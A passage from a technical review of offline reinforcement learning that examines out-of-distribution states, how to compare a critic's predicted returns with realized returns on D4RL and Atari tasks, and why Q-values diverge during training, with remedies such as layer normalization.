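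Unlogged actions can lead a policy into unfamiliar states, but so can randomness in the environment, including its starting state, and outside disturbances such as wind (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*). The paper defines an out-of-data state as one that the deployed policy can reach but that has zero density in the log. With continuous states, hardly any visited state matches a logged one exactly, so a practical test needs a threshold, just as for actions.

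In a state far from the logged data, it makes little sense to ask whether an action has support, because there are no logged actions to compare it with. Mao and colleagues therefore define out-of-distribution actions only in logged states. Behavior models are also unreliable far from the data, so it is better to score how familiar the state is first. Wang and colleagues do this with diffusion reconstruction error, which they compute for both states and actions.

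### Errors on logged states and on visited states

Park and colleagues tested whether performance depends more on what a policy does in logged states or in the states it visits. They trained IQL agents offline on six D4RL tasks, including mazes, a kitchen and a simulated hand, and then continued training them online. Throughout the online phase, they measured the mean squared difference between the agent's action and an expert's in states from the training data, states from held-out logged data and states the agent visited.

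In many of the tasks, online learning reduced the error in visited states while the other two errors stayed flat. The error in visited states was also the best predictor of performance. Park and colleagues conclude that offline algorithms may already learn nearly the best policy they can on logged states, and that poor generalization to the states met at test time often limits performance.

The flat curves are weaker evidence than they look. Online learning adds data from the states the agent visits, so the error should fall on those states first, even if it could still be reduced on logged states. Squared error can also mislead when several actions are equally good, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

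A smaller experiment in the paper is more convincing. Park and colleagues trained two policies by imitation to steer a four-legged robot through a maze. One received the robot's position as plain coordinates, and the other received the same coordinates after a reversible transformation, so both had the same information. Their errors on training and held-out data were nearly identical, but the policy with transformed coordinates had a lower error in the states it visited and performed much better. Neither policy used a critic, so value errors cannot explain the difference, and measuring average error on logged states would not have revealed it.

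One of their remedies is to collect data that cover more states, even at the cost of worse actions. Another changes the deployed action without any retraining:

a ← a + β ∇ₐQ(s, a)

This shifts each action slightly in the direction that raises its Q-value fastest, and β now sets the step size. It improved on plain IQL in many of the eight tasks tested. The target actions used in training stay the same, so the change could be detected only by measuring deployed actions.

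### Steering back towards the log

Mao and colleagues' method, SCAS, trains the policy to return from unfamiliar states to logged ones. It adds random noise to a logged state *s* to imitate an unfamiliar one, then uses a learned model of the environment to predict where the policy's action would lead from there. A penalty grows with the squared distance between that prediction and the logged next state *s′*. The penalty is weighted by exp(α(V(*s′*) − V(*s*))), which favors returning to logged states with higher value.

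To check the effect, Mao and colleagues collected 50,000 states from each trained policy on HalfCheetah medium-expert and plotted them against the logged states. CQL and TD3+BC reached states outside the data, and those states had extremely low values under a policy trained online. Almost all the states SCAS visited were within the logged region. The plot uses t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and preserves neighborhoods better than distances, so it cannot show how far outside the data CQL and TD3+BC went.

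The scores suggest that such excursions need not lower performance much. On that dataset, TD3+BC scored 90.7 and SCAS 91.7, although CQL scored only 75.6. SCAS has a larger lead across all twelve datasets for the three robots, averaging 67.5 against CQL's 59.1 and TD3+BC's 58.2. But Mao and colleagues prove that its penalty also discourages unlogged actions in logged states, so state correction may not explain all of that lead.

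Adding disturbances tests recovery more directly. Mao and colleagues added noise to the agents' actions for up to 40 steps per episode, which pushes an agent off course regardless of its policy. On four datasets, SCAS lost less return than TD3+BC, CQL and an earlier state-correction method. However, the test suited SCAS because it had trained on noisy states.

### Later tests of unfamiliar states

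Researchers can also choose unfamiliar starting states. *RAD* (2025) describes a method that retrieves promising states from the log as targets for the agent. In one test, agents trained on medium-replay data start in states from the random dataset. Some of these states may be familiar, since medium-replay includes the early, nearly random stages of training. A stricter test removes every trajectory that enters one corner of a maze and starts the agents in that corner. The retrieval method held up better than the baselines in both tests.

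*One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (2025) instead compares policies' actions with the expert's in states from the expert dataset, which are largely unfamiliar to agents trained on medium or medium-replay data. On HalfCheetah, the new method had a mean squared error of 0.458 after training on medium data and 0.560 after training on medium-replay data, against 0.462 and 0.582 for an earlier diffusion-based method. These differences are small, and the agents may never reach the expert's states, so the test is less informative about deployment than Park and colleagues' error in visited states.

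Lower value estimates do not necessarily harm behavior in new settings. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, trained networks to reproduce deliberately pessimistic Q-values for a two-jointed arm mounted at four angles, a quarter turn apart, and tested them at other angles. Performance stayed close to optimal when the pessimism was the same at every rotation, even with value errors ten times the maximum return, but when the pessimism differed between rotations, performance fell as the pessimism grew. The average size of the value error would therefore have been a poor predictor of how well the policy generalizes.

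Whether the actor or the critic causes failures in unfamiliar states remains an open question. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies value generalization as a fundamental bottleneck in tasks where the agent must reach specified goals. Standard value networks generalized incorrectly under several algorithms, and a different network structure gave much more accurate values. This is compatible with some of Park and colleagues' own results, since on their large maze task value learning mattered more than the choice of actor training. Where an expert policy exists, one could compare the critic's values for the expert's action and the actor's action in each visited state. If the critic assigns the expert's action a higher value, the actor has failed to use what the critic learned; if it assigns a worse action a higher value, the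 error is in the critic.

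## Comparing predicted returns with realized returns

With a simulator, researchers can check a critic's prediction by running the policy and adding up what it earns. The value gap is the average difference between the two:

value gap = average of [Q(s₀, π(s₀)) − G(s₀)]

Here s₀ is the state where a run starts, π(s₀) is the policy's action there, and G(s₀) is the discounted return the policy then obtains. A positive gap means overestimation.

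To measure the gap, a researcher would:

1. Save the actor and the critic at the same point in training, and choose a set of start states.
2. Record the critic's Q-value for the policy's action in each start state.
3. Put the simulator into that state, take the same action and follow the policy until the episode ends.
4. Add up the rewards, multiplying the reward after *t* steps by γᵗ, with the γ used in training.
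5. Subtract the realized return from the predicted one, and average over the start states.

Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 3 at every step, then falls after 200 steps, which ends the episode. At γ = 0.99, its discounted return is 3 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) / 0.01, or about 260. If the critic predicted 290, the gap for that start state is +30.

### Choices that change the answer

Even a perfect critic can show a large gap between predicted and realized returns if the two measure different things. For example, if a robot earns a reward of 3 at every step and never falls, the correct Q-value is 300.

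D4RL scores are computed from undiscounted returns. This robot earns 3,000 over an episode of 1,000 steps, and subtracting that from a correct discounted prediction of 300 gives a gap of −2,700. The same kind of error occurs if the algorithm rescales the rewards for training but the simulator reports them on their original scale.

The start states can be the task's initial states or states sampled from the log. Testing at initial states shows how well the critic predicts the return the policy will get when deployed. *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) uses initial states, but it has no simulator, so it has to compare the predictions with logged returns, which came from the behavior policy. Initial states are also rare in the log (one in a thousand if every episode runs to full length), so testing only there reveals little about the critic's accuracy in the states it mostly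 trained on. States sampled from the log cover that training data better, but using them requires a simulator that can restart from any logged state.

The runs must start from the same states where the predictions are made. For example, the true value might be 260 when a robot is standing still and 300 once it is moving. If a researcher averages predictions over logged states, in most of which the robot is moving, but starts every run from a standstill, even a perfect critic will appear to overestimate returns by about 40.

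Time limits also affect the comparison. D4RL stops the robots after 1,000 steps even if they are still running. Critics usually treat this cut-off as if the episode continued, so their predictions include the reward beyond it. For a run that starts at step 0, the missing reward is only about 0.004% of the total. If a run starts from a state logged at step 800 and the step count carries on from there, 13% is missing. With start times spread evenly over the episode, the missing share averages about 10%, which gives a perfect critic a gap of +30. Restarting the step count for each run avoids this gap. A fall, unlike the time limit, does end the rewards.

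SAC and algorithms built on it add an entropy bonus to the reward at each step, equal to the negative log density of the chosen action multiplied by a small weight. The critic's values can include these future bonuses, while the realized return usually doesn't. A bonus averaging 0.2 per step would raise the predictions by about 20. The bonus can also be negative, because the density of a concentrated policy can exceed 1. A common setting aims for an average log density equal to the number of action dimensions. With Hopper's three dimensions and a weight of 0.05, the bonus would lower the predictions by about 15. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* includes the bonus only in the last step of its targets. Alternatively, the researcher can add the bonuses to the realized return.

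The policy being run should also be the one the critic evaluates. SAC's critic estimates the value of an actor that samples its actions, but researchers often test the actor using its central action instead. The central action may give a higher return than sampled actions, which would make the gap more negative.

If returns have a standard deviation of 60 across runs, the average of 10 runs has a standard error of 19, and the average of 100 runs has a standard error of 6. With 10 runs, a gap of −7 could easily be due to chance. More runs of the same agent do not remove the variation between training seeds, so the researcher should also train several agents.

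Overestimates and underestimates can cancel in the mean. If the critic is 20 too low in 90% of states and 180 too high in the rest, the mean gap is zero. The maximum gap over the start states would reveal the overestimation, but it tends to grow with the number of states sampled and partly reflects unlucky runs when outcomes are random.

### A ceiling that needs no runs

Some Q-values are too high for any policy to earn. If the largest possible reward is positive, no return can exceed that reward divided by 1 − γ, because

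r_max + γ r_max + γ² r_max + … = r_max / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, any Q-value above 100 times the largest reward is wrong. A learned critic can still exceed this limit. Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood* that the limit bounds true values but not a network's output for unlogged actions.

Knowledge of the task often gives a tighter ceiling. In D4RL's AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. If reaching the goal ends the episode, no Q-value should exceed 1, although the general formula gives a ceiling of 100. The largest reward used in that formula should come from the task's definition where possible, since a better policy may earn larger rewards than any in the log. If rewards are never negative, any negative Q-value is also wrong.

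A critic that fails the check is overestimating, but one that passes may still overestimate badly. In an experiment on Walker2d medium data, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* trained critics with no pessimism penalty. One setting produced an average Q-value of about 4 × 10¹¹, and another produced 476. The second value would be plausible for an excellent policy, since the D4RL expert earns about 4.6 per step on this robot, or roughly 460 after discounting. However, the policies from both settings scored −0.2, slightly worse than a random policy.

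### The 2020 comparison of CQL, BEAR and ensembles

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, published the best-known table of value gaps. They designed CQL to underestimate: with a large enough penalty, they prove that the policy's expected Q-value in each logged state is at most its true value. The proof covers Q-values stored in a table and some kinds of function approximation, but not deep networks in general. They therefore tested the claim on three Hopper datasets, including "mixed", an earlier name for medium-replay. They averaged the critic's predictions over states in the dataset and subtracted the policy's actual discounted return:

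| Method | Medium-expert | Mixed | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −43.20 | −10.93 | −7.48 |
| CQL without the term that raises logged actions | −151.36 | −22.87 | −156.70 |
| BEAR | +65.93 | +1,399.46 | +4.32 |
| Minimum over 2 critics | +3.71 million | +15 million | +26 trillion |
| Minimum over 4 critics | +2.93 million | +59,930 | +438 million |
| Minimum over 10 critics | +320,000 | +8,920 | +1.12 trillion |
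| Minimum over 20 critics | +24,050 | +2,470 | +885,000 |

The ceiling check alone would have detected the largest errors. The D4RL expert earns about 3.2 per step on Hopper. Even a robot that earned 10 per step could not have a discounted return above 1,000, yet every ensemble's gap and BEAR's gap on mixed data are larger than that. Detecting the smaller gaps requires running the policies.

Taking the minimum over several critics is a standard guard against overestimation. It works when their estimates differ, because the lowest then tends to be conservative, but it can't remove an error that all the critics share. Twenty critics did better than two on every dataset, but on medium data ten did far worse than four. When values grow without limit, the gap between predicted and realized returns also depends on when training stopped, so the exact ranking of such huge gaps may mean little.

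BEAR's results are more relevant to the question of support, because its constraint is meant to keep the actor inside the support. Its gap still ranged from +4 on medium data to +1,399 on mixed data. Either the constraint failed on mixed data, or the critic's value estimates were wrong even for supported actions. The table contains no likelihoods, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

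A gap also needs to be compared with the return. BEAR's listed score on medium-expert data is 4.0, which corresponds to an undiscounted return of about 110 per episode, so an overestimate of 66 is serious. CQL's score of 111.0 corresponds to a discounted return of roughly 360 if the robot keeps hopping for the whole episode, and an underestimate of 43 is about 12% of that. However, the BEAR scores come from Fu and colleagues and may not be from the same trained agents as the gaps.

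The comparison covers only one robot and gives no margins of error. Kumar and colleagues also do not specify which states the runs started from. That omission hardly matters for a gap of a million, but it could matter for a gap of −7.

### Why two papers disagree about CQL

Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization*, measured the gap again for CQL and for their own algorithm, CBOP. CBOP uses a learned model of the environment to look several steps ahead, then lowers each target by a multiple of its estimated uncertainty. They sampled states from the dataset and ran each policy from those states until termination. The table shows their Hopper results beside the earlier ones, where "highest" is the largest gap in any sampled state:

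| Hopper dataset | CQL mean, Kumar and colleagues | CQL mean, Jeong and colleagues | CQL highest | CBOP mean | CBOP highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | −7.48 | −61.84 | −3.20 | −55.83 | −16.21 |
| Medium-replay | −10.93 | −142.89 | −28.73 | −172.45 | −39.45 |
| Medium-expert | −43.20 | −79.67 | −5.16 | −114.39 | −11.24 |

Both papers find that CQL underestimates its return, and the highest gaps show that it did so in every sampled state. But the new mean gaps are 2 to 13 times as large as the old ones.

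One likely reason is that Jeong and colleagues used the second version of the D4RL datasets, whereas the scores in the CQL paper come from the original release. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that CQL scored 48.6 on Hopper medium-replay with the original data and 88.7 with the later version. If a policy achieves a higher return while its critic predicts the same value, the gap becomes more negative.

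The start states may differ too. If Kumar and colleagues ran their policies from the task's initial states, they compared predictions for one set of states with returns from another. The gap also depends directly on the strength of CQL's penalty, which the original implementation adjusts automatically during training. Nobody varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. A published gap is specific to the trained agents and protocol that produced it, and can change with either even when the algorithm stays the same.

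Jeong and colleagues also found negative mean gaps on the other two robots, from −157 to −363 for CQL and from −76 to −211 for CBOP. These numbers are not directly comparable with Hopper's, because HalfCheetah's rewards are much larger. CQL scores about 47 on HalfCheetah medium, which corresponds to a discounted return of roughly 555 if the robot runs at a steady speed. CQL's gap on that dataset is −222, about 40% of the return.

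### What a negative gap costs

CQL's underestimation follows from its penalty. If the algorithm kept its Q-values in a table, each update would set

Q(s, a) = target − α (π(a | s) / β(a | s) − 1)

where α is the penalty's weight. Suppose the log contains action A 80% of the time and action B 20% of the time. If the policy always takes A, the penalty lowers the value of A by α(1/0.8 − 1), or 0.25α. If the policy always takes B, the penalty lowers the value of B by 4α. Bootstrapping adds the same deduction for every later step, so at γ = 0.99 the totals can reach 25α and 400α.

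Both actions are well inside the support, but the deduction for always taking B is 16 times the deduction for always taking A. The penalty depends on how far the policy departs from the logged frequencies, even when it takes no unsupported action. The "−1" in the formula comes from the term that raises the values of logged actions. Without that term, the deductions for A and B would be 1.25α and 5α, which explains why the second row of the 2020 table is more negative than the first.

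Because these deductions are uneven, they can turn the policy away from a good action that is merely uncommon. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* tests a way to soften them. The method, CPQL, keeps CQL's penalty but uses a target that looks further ahead:

Gᵢ = rᵢ + γ [(1 − λ) Q(sᵢ₊₁, π(sᵢ₊₁)) + λ Gᵢ₊₁]

At λ = 0, this is the ordinary one-step target. A larger λ gives more weight to the rewards logged over the next few steps and less to the critic's estimate for the actor's action. Because those rewards followed from logged actions, the critic learns the value of a mixed policy that follows the behavior policy with probability λ and the actor otherwise. In the paper's analysis, this mixing multiplies the deduction for a given actor by 1 − λ. At λ = 0.7, the 4α deduction for always taking B would fall to 1.2α.

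To see the effect, the paper collected 200,000 steps from a Walker2d policy with a score of 20 and trained agents on them with the same α of 5:

| Policy | Score | Average Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior policy | 20 | about 193 |
| CQL | 45.9 | 75.9 |
| CPQL, λ = 0.3 | 63.5 | 129.6 |
| CPQL, λ = 0.7 | 81.3 | 174.3 |
| Optimal policy | 100 | about 268 |

CQL's policy scored more than twice as high as the behavior policy, but its critic's average value was less than half the behavior policy's. Choosing between the two policies by these values would have selected the worse one. If the true value of CQL's policy lies between those of the behavior policy and the optimal policy, the critic underestimated it by about 117 to 192. Under the same assumption, CPQL's critic at λ = 0.7 underestimated its policy's value by 18 to 94.

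The scores rise as pessimism decreases, but the experiment doesn't prove that less pessimism caused the improvement. A larger λ also puts more real rewards into the targets, which could improve the ranking of actions by itself. It also makes the gap between predicted and realized returns harder to interpret, because a perfect critic would predict the return of the mixed policy rather than the actor's. The gap is similarly hard to interpret for IQL, whose critic doesn't evaluate its actor either.

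Average Q-values alone can also be misleading about pessimism. In a second experiment, on HalfCheetah, the paper combined CQL's penalty with different multi-step targets. CPQL had an average Q-value of 214 and a score of 39.6, while a simpler multi-step target had 128 and 31.0. The paper interprets the higher Q-value as milder pessimism. But HalfCheetah episodes don't end early, so the scores correspond to discounted returns of roughly 464 and 357. The average Q-values are then about 250 and 229 below the returns, so most of the difference between them may reflect CPQL's better policy.

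A more negative gap also does not always go with a worse policy, because a pessimistic critic can still rank actions well. CBOP underestimated returns more than CQL did on Hopper medium-replay and medium-expert, but it scored higher on both (104.3 and 111.6, versus 88.7 and 105.6 for CQL).

The sign of the error is worth reporting because it distinguishes overestimation from underestimation. *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects its Q-values with adjustable strength and compares them with Monte Carlo returns (returns averaged over simulated runs) on two Walker2d datasets. The absolute error first falls as the correction strengthens, then rises again. The paper suggests that the later rise is underestimation, which is plausible, but confirming it would require the signed error.

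The harm from underestimation is clearer when an agent continues learning online. *Rainbow-DemoRL* (2026) reports that CQL tends to underestimate severely, so the Q-values have to return to the correct scale before online training can improve the policy. In the experiments with CPQL, the performance of agents that switched from CQL to SAC initially dropped more when α was larger. Agents pretrained with CPQL avoided the drop or recovered from it quickly.

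### Errors that the average hides

The value gap tests the critic only on actions that the policy chooses. If the critic badly undervalues a good action, training won't steer the policy toward it, so the gap won't include the error.

Yao and colleagues examined such errors in single states. They used a simulated double pendulum on a cart, a task with a one-dimensional action, and collected a million samples from a policy trained online with SAC. They took the two most frequent states in the data and recorded the critic's Q-value in each for every action from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They obtained the true values by Monte Carlo, taking the same action in the same state and then following the policy.

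In the first state, the action with the highest true value lay between −0.5 and 0.5, where the log had few actions, though it had some on both sides of that range. In the second, it lay between 0.3 and 1, near the edge of the data, where logged actions were also sparse. TD3+BC's critic was inaccurate in both ranges, and an average over the policy's chosen actions could have missed these errors.

SQOG, the paper's own method, adds noise to logged actions and trains the critic to give each noisy action nearly the same value as the original. Its critic followed the true values much more closely in both states. Across twelve D4RL datasets for the three robots, SQOG averaged 70.7 and TD3+BC averaged 58.2. These results are consistent with the idea that more accurate values for nearby unlogged actions lead to better policies, but they don't establish that link for walking robots because the values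 were compared in only two states of a pendulum.

The curves are easy to draw only because the action has one dimension. A step of 0.01 gives 201 actions per state for the pendulum, but would give more than 8 million for Hopper. For the robots, Yao and colleagues instead report the difference between the critic's values and Monte Carlo values after normalizing both. Normalization can hide an error of scale. For example, if each set is divided by its own maximum, a critic whose values are all ten times too high will appear perfect.

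### Interpreting a small gap

A small gap means that the policy earns about what its critic predicts, on average, from the states tested. The policy may still be poor, because one that falls immediately has a gap near zero if its critic correctly predicts the low return. On Hopper medium, BEAR's gap was slightly closer to zero than CQL's, but its listed score was lower, at 47.6 against CQL's 58.0.

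Errors that cancel can also produce a small gap. If the critic overestimates an unlogged action by 100 and a pessimism penalty lowers its value by 100, the prediction is correct only because the penalty happens to be the right size. The same penalty might be too weak in another state or for another actor trained on the same critic. Measuring the gap state by state, or plotting a histogram of errors against an independently trained critic, is more likely to reveal this.

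The gap between predicted and realized returns does not directly measure support, since Q-values can be right or wrong for both logged and unlogged actions. Recording the log-likelihood of the chosen action beside the gap in each start state helps to show whether the errors involve unlogged actions. If the overestimates are concentrated where the likelihood is low, unlogged actions become a more likely explanation, though the error may also have come from a later action in the run or from targets earlier in training.

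## Following Q-values during training

A Q-value curve tracks the critic's estimates throughout training, whereas the value gap describes the critic at one moment. The curve shows when the estimates began to rise and whether they were still rising at the end.

### Making the curve

To make one, a researcher would:

1. Draw a batch of logged states before training starts, and keep it.
2. Every few thousand updates, compute the critic's Q-value for the actor's current action in each of these states, and average the results.
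3. At the same checkpoints, run the policy in the simulator and record its return.
4. Plot the average Q-value on a logarithmic scale, with the return beside it on an ordinary scale.

If the batch of states is fixed, the curve changes only when the critic or the actor changes. Drawing a new batch at each checkpoint would add fluctuations from the choice of states. Some researchers average the Q-values of logged actions instead of the actor's actions, because training already computes those Q-values. That curve can rise later, because overestimating an unlogged action affects the Q-values of logged actions only through the targets.

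The logarithmic scale can show growth from 100 to a trillion on one plot, but it hides moderate errors. If a critic predicts 390 where the true value is 300, the curve is only 0.11 powers of ten too high, which is hard to see on an axis that runs from one to a million. A logarithmic axis also cannot show negative numbers. Plotting the absolute value |Q| gets around this, but makes a fall to −10,000 look the same as a rise to 10,000.

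Plotting each training run separately is better than averaging the runs. If Q-values settle at 200 in four runs and reach a million in a fifth, their mean is about 200,000, which is far from the value in any run.

### Three shapes to look for

Q-values normally rise at first because a new network's outputs are near zero, while the correct value may be 300. The true values also increase as the policy improves. A rise is suspicious if it continues after returns stop improving, or if the Q-values exceed the highest return the task allows.

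When Q-values diverge, they keep rising for as long as training continues. They eventually exceed the maximum possible return, which shows that they are overestimates.

A curve can also level off at a value that is too high. In the earlier example with ten unlogged actions, the Q-values settled near 152 although the correct value was 0. Such a curve looks normal, so the only way to detect the error is to compare the Q-values with the ceiling or with realized returns.

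In the third shape, Q-values rise late in training while returns fall. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, found this in Diffusion Q-learning (Diff-QL), which trains a diffusion model as its actor and adds an imitation term. They varied the weight of that term on a large AntMaze task. At 0.5, the agent reached a decent score before its Q-values rose sharply and the score dropped to zero. At 10, the Q-values stayed stable, but the score was zero throughout because the logged behavior was too poor to imitate so closely.

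Reporting only the best score during training hides a late collapse. On one medium-sized AntMaze task, Diff-QL's published best score was 79.8. When Yue and colleagues reran the official code and averaged the last ten checkpoints, they got 0.0. A late rise in Q-values is therefore a possible signal to stop training.

### The first experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues published Q-value curves in the paper that introduced BCQ. They trained DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an actor-critic algorithm and forerunner of TD3, on three datasets for the Hopper robot:

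| Dataset | Where the data came from | Offline agent's value estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything a DDPG agent recorded in 1 million steps, with strong noise added to its actions | Highly unstable |
| Concurrent | The growing record of an online DDPG agent that trained at the same time | Divergent |
| Imitation | 1 million transitions from a trained expert | Rapidly divergent |

In each case, the offline agent performed much worse than the agent that had collected the data. The plots also show a Monte Carlo estimate of the offline agent's true value, so the gap between this estimate and the Q-values is visible throughout training.

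The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and data. The online agent's values were stable, but the offline agent did worse in every trial. Only the online agent could try the actions it overvalued and learn from the results. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that even the differences between the two agents' initial policies were enough for extrapolation error to seriously harm the offline agent's performance.

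The final-buffer experiment is evidence that noisy, varied data do not guarantee stable value estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues report that the agent in the imitation experiment quickly learned to take non-expert actions because its critic overestimated their value.

Kumar and colleagues trained SAC on expert HalfCheetah data and produced a similar pair of plots, with one curve for each dataset size. At every size, the returns were negative while the Q-values were huge and positive, so even the sign of the critic's estimates was wrong.

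Later in 2019, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison to nine Atari games. A partially trained deep Q-network (DQN), a Q-learning agent for tasks with a limited set of actions, supplied 10 million transitions per game. The DQN acted at random a fifth of the time in 80% of its episodes. The offline agents then trained for 10 million steps. The researchers plotted the offline agents' Q-values, averaged over 5,000 batches of 32 transitions and three training runs.

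Standard algorithms, including DQN, did poorly in this setting. BCQ performed best in every game, and the strongest algorithms also had stable value estimates. But in most games BCQ only matched the DQN that collected the data, with that DQN's random actions removed. BCQ's value estimates were therefore stable while it was doing something close to imitation.

The KL-Control algorithm, which penalizes departures from a model of the behavior policy, often started well and then failed. Its performance dropped when its Q-values fell steeply. In Enduro and Seaquest, where its Q-values did not diverge, it performed well. Q-values can therefore diverge downwards as well as upwards. However, KL-Control's targets add the log-probability of the logged action to half the reward, so its Q-values don't predict return alone. Their fall indicates instability but doesn't measure how far the critic underestimated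 the return.

### How an update can push its own target away

These experiments linked diverging values to poor performance but did not show why some critics diverge and others settle. Yue and colleagues looked for the cause in how neural networks generalize.

When training changes a network's weights to correct its output for one input, the outputs for other inputs change too. The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly two inputs are linked in this way:

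k(x, x′) = ∇Q(x) · ∇Q(x′)

Here *x* and *x′* are state-action pairs, and ∇Q(x) lists how much the Q-value of *x* changes with each weight. The kernel is large when the same weights strongly affect both Q-values in the same direction, so raising one value raises the other.

For a log of M transitions, let X be the logged state-action pairs and X\* the next states, each paired with the action that currently has the highest Q-value there. The list of errors is

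u = Q(X) − (r + γQ(X\*))

An update treats the target as fixed and moves the weights a small step, with learning rate η, in the direction that reduces the squared errors. For a small enough step, the Q-values change by

change in Q(X) = −η G(X, X) u

change in Q(X\*) = −η G(X\*, X) u

where G(X, X) is the matrix of kernel values between all the logged pairs, and G(X\*, X) is the matrix of kernel values between the pairs in the targets and the logged ones. The second change matters because the next update uses Q(X\*) in its target. Subtracting γ times the second change from the first gives the new error:

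u(t+1) = (I + ηA) u(t), with A = γG(X\*, X) − G(X, X)

I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers it multiplies unchanged. The derivation assumes that the highest-valued actions stay the same from one update to the next.

With a single transition, A is a number. Suppose the Q-value is 10 below its target, the kernel of the logged pair with itself is 1, and its kernel with the pair in the target is 1.2. At η = 0.1, the update raises the logged value by 1 and the next state's value by 1.2, which raises the target by 0.99 × 1.2 = 1.188. The error therefore grows from 10 to 10.188. If the second kernel were 0.8, the target would rise by 0.792 and the error would shrink to 9.792.

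Yue and colleagues call this process self-excitation. For one transition, it begins when the value in the target rises by more than 1/γ times as much as the logged value. This is the same condition that produces unlimited growth in the earlier example with ten unlogged actions.

With many transitions, the errors affect one another. An eigenvector of A is a pattern of errors that each update multiplies by 1 + ηλ, where λ is its eigenvalue. A pattern with a positive λ grows at every step. If λ is complex, the pattern also oscillates, and it grows if the real part of λ is positive. The Q-values therefore diverge if any eigenvalue of A has a positive real part. Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the self-excite eigenvalue measure (SEEM).

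This condition describes the rest of training only if the kernel also keeps the same proportions between pairs. Yue and colleagues assume that training eventually reaches such a steady state, and they observed one in every D4RL robot and AntMaze task they examined.

### Predicting the growth

To test SEEM on D4RL, Yue and colleagues trained TD3 without an imitation term and replaced the slowly updated target network with a direct copy of the current critic. They varied the discount factor, since a larger γ increases the first term of A. The runs with a positive SEEM eventually had Q-values above a million. Within a run, SEEM and the Q-values surged at the same time, which supports the explanation but means that SEEM gives little advance warning.

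A constant λ would make the errors grow exponentially, but a diverging network's weights also grow, which strengthens the kernel. The theory therefore also predicts that under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the errors grow faster than exponentially and the values become infinite after a finite number of steps. In a two-layer network, the inverse of the error's size should fall linearly to zero.

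Yue and colleagues tested this on a deliberately simple task, because explosions in D4RL happened too quickly to follow. An agent moves around a plane by choosing one of eight directions, and every reward is zero, so the correct Q-values are all zero. The dataset contained 100 state-action pairs. They fitted a line to the inverse error from step 450 to step 500:

1/‖u‖ ≈ 0.87 − 0.00144t

The line predicted a breakdown at step 605, where the network's values and weights did become undefined. According to the fit, the error grew only from about 4.5 to 6.6 during those 50 steps, then reached about 140 by step 600. The prediction was precise, but the network was already in its final phase when the prediction was made.

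Most offline algorithms use Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. So in the final phase of divergence, each weight moves by about the same amount at every update, however large the errors become. The weights grow in proportion to time *t*, and the output of a network with L layers grows as tᴸ. On D4RL, Yue and colleagues found that the Q-values of three-layer critics grew in proportion to t³, as predicted.

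Q-values that grow cubically can seem to converge when plotted on a logarithmic axis. They would increase eightfold between steps 100,000 and 200,000 but only 37% between steps 900,000 and 1 million, so the curve would seem to flatten even though the values were rising faster in absolute terms. If time is also on a logarithmic scale, cubic growth appears as a straight line with a slope of 3.

In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found the same downward bend in online training. They trained SAC with very wide critics and several updates per environment step, and stopped a run when its critic loss exceeded 100 million or its average |Q| exceeded one million. In the 72 stopped runs they analyzed for curvature, log |Q| bent downwards before the stop, so extending the early growth as a straight line predicted failure too soon, by a median of 32,000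 steps on the Walker2d robot.

Early growth in |Q| still helped rank runs by how soon they would fail. Bu and colleagues measured the slope of log |Q| between steps 5,000 and 15,000, with four updates per step, then recorded which runs they had to stop by step 80,000. Among comparable pairs of runs, the one with faster early growth failed first about 78% of the time on Walker2d and 98% on Ant (chance is 50%). A low |Q| at step 15,000 did not mean a run was safe, since |Q| in the failing Walker2d runs still had to grow by a median factor of 122 before they failed.

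The slope was useful only within one configuration, and for TD3 the forecast was no better than chance. A fixed alarm level also had problems. Of the 33 Walker2d runs that survived to step 80,000, 18 ended with |Q| at or above the lowest level at which another run had failed. A HalfCheetah run whose |Q| passed 1,000 finished with less than half its best return but never triggered the stopping rule. Because the agents were collecting new data, these rates do not apply directly to offline training.

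### Why the preferred actions move to the edge

Yue and colleagues measured the size of the actions with the highest Q-values, as a fraction of the largest size the task allows. When Q-values diverged, this fraction was close to 1, meaning that the highest-valued actions were extreme ones, such as the strongest possible torques at a robot's joints. The fraction was much lower for logged actions.

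They trace this to the commonly used ReLU network, whose output is piecewise linear. Far from the data, the output follows a single straight line, so a small change in slope near the data causes a large change far away. In a two-layer example, they computed the kernel, which measures how much changing the output at one input changes it at another. Changing the output at a reference point, (0.1, 0.2), changed the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much.

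An update that raises the Q-values of logged actions can raise those of extreme actions even more. Once an extreme action has the highest Q-value, the target uses that value, and the next update raises it again. The same action keeps the highest Q-value, which helps explain why the steady state in the theory can persist.

### Layer normalization as a remedy

If divergence comes from how the critic generalizes, changing the critic's network could prevent it without restricting the actor. One such change is layer normalization, which subtracts the mean from the signals in a hidden layer and divides them by their standard deviation. This keeps the signals from growing as an input moves further from the data.

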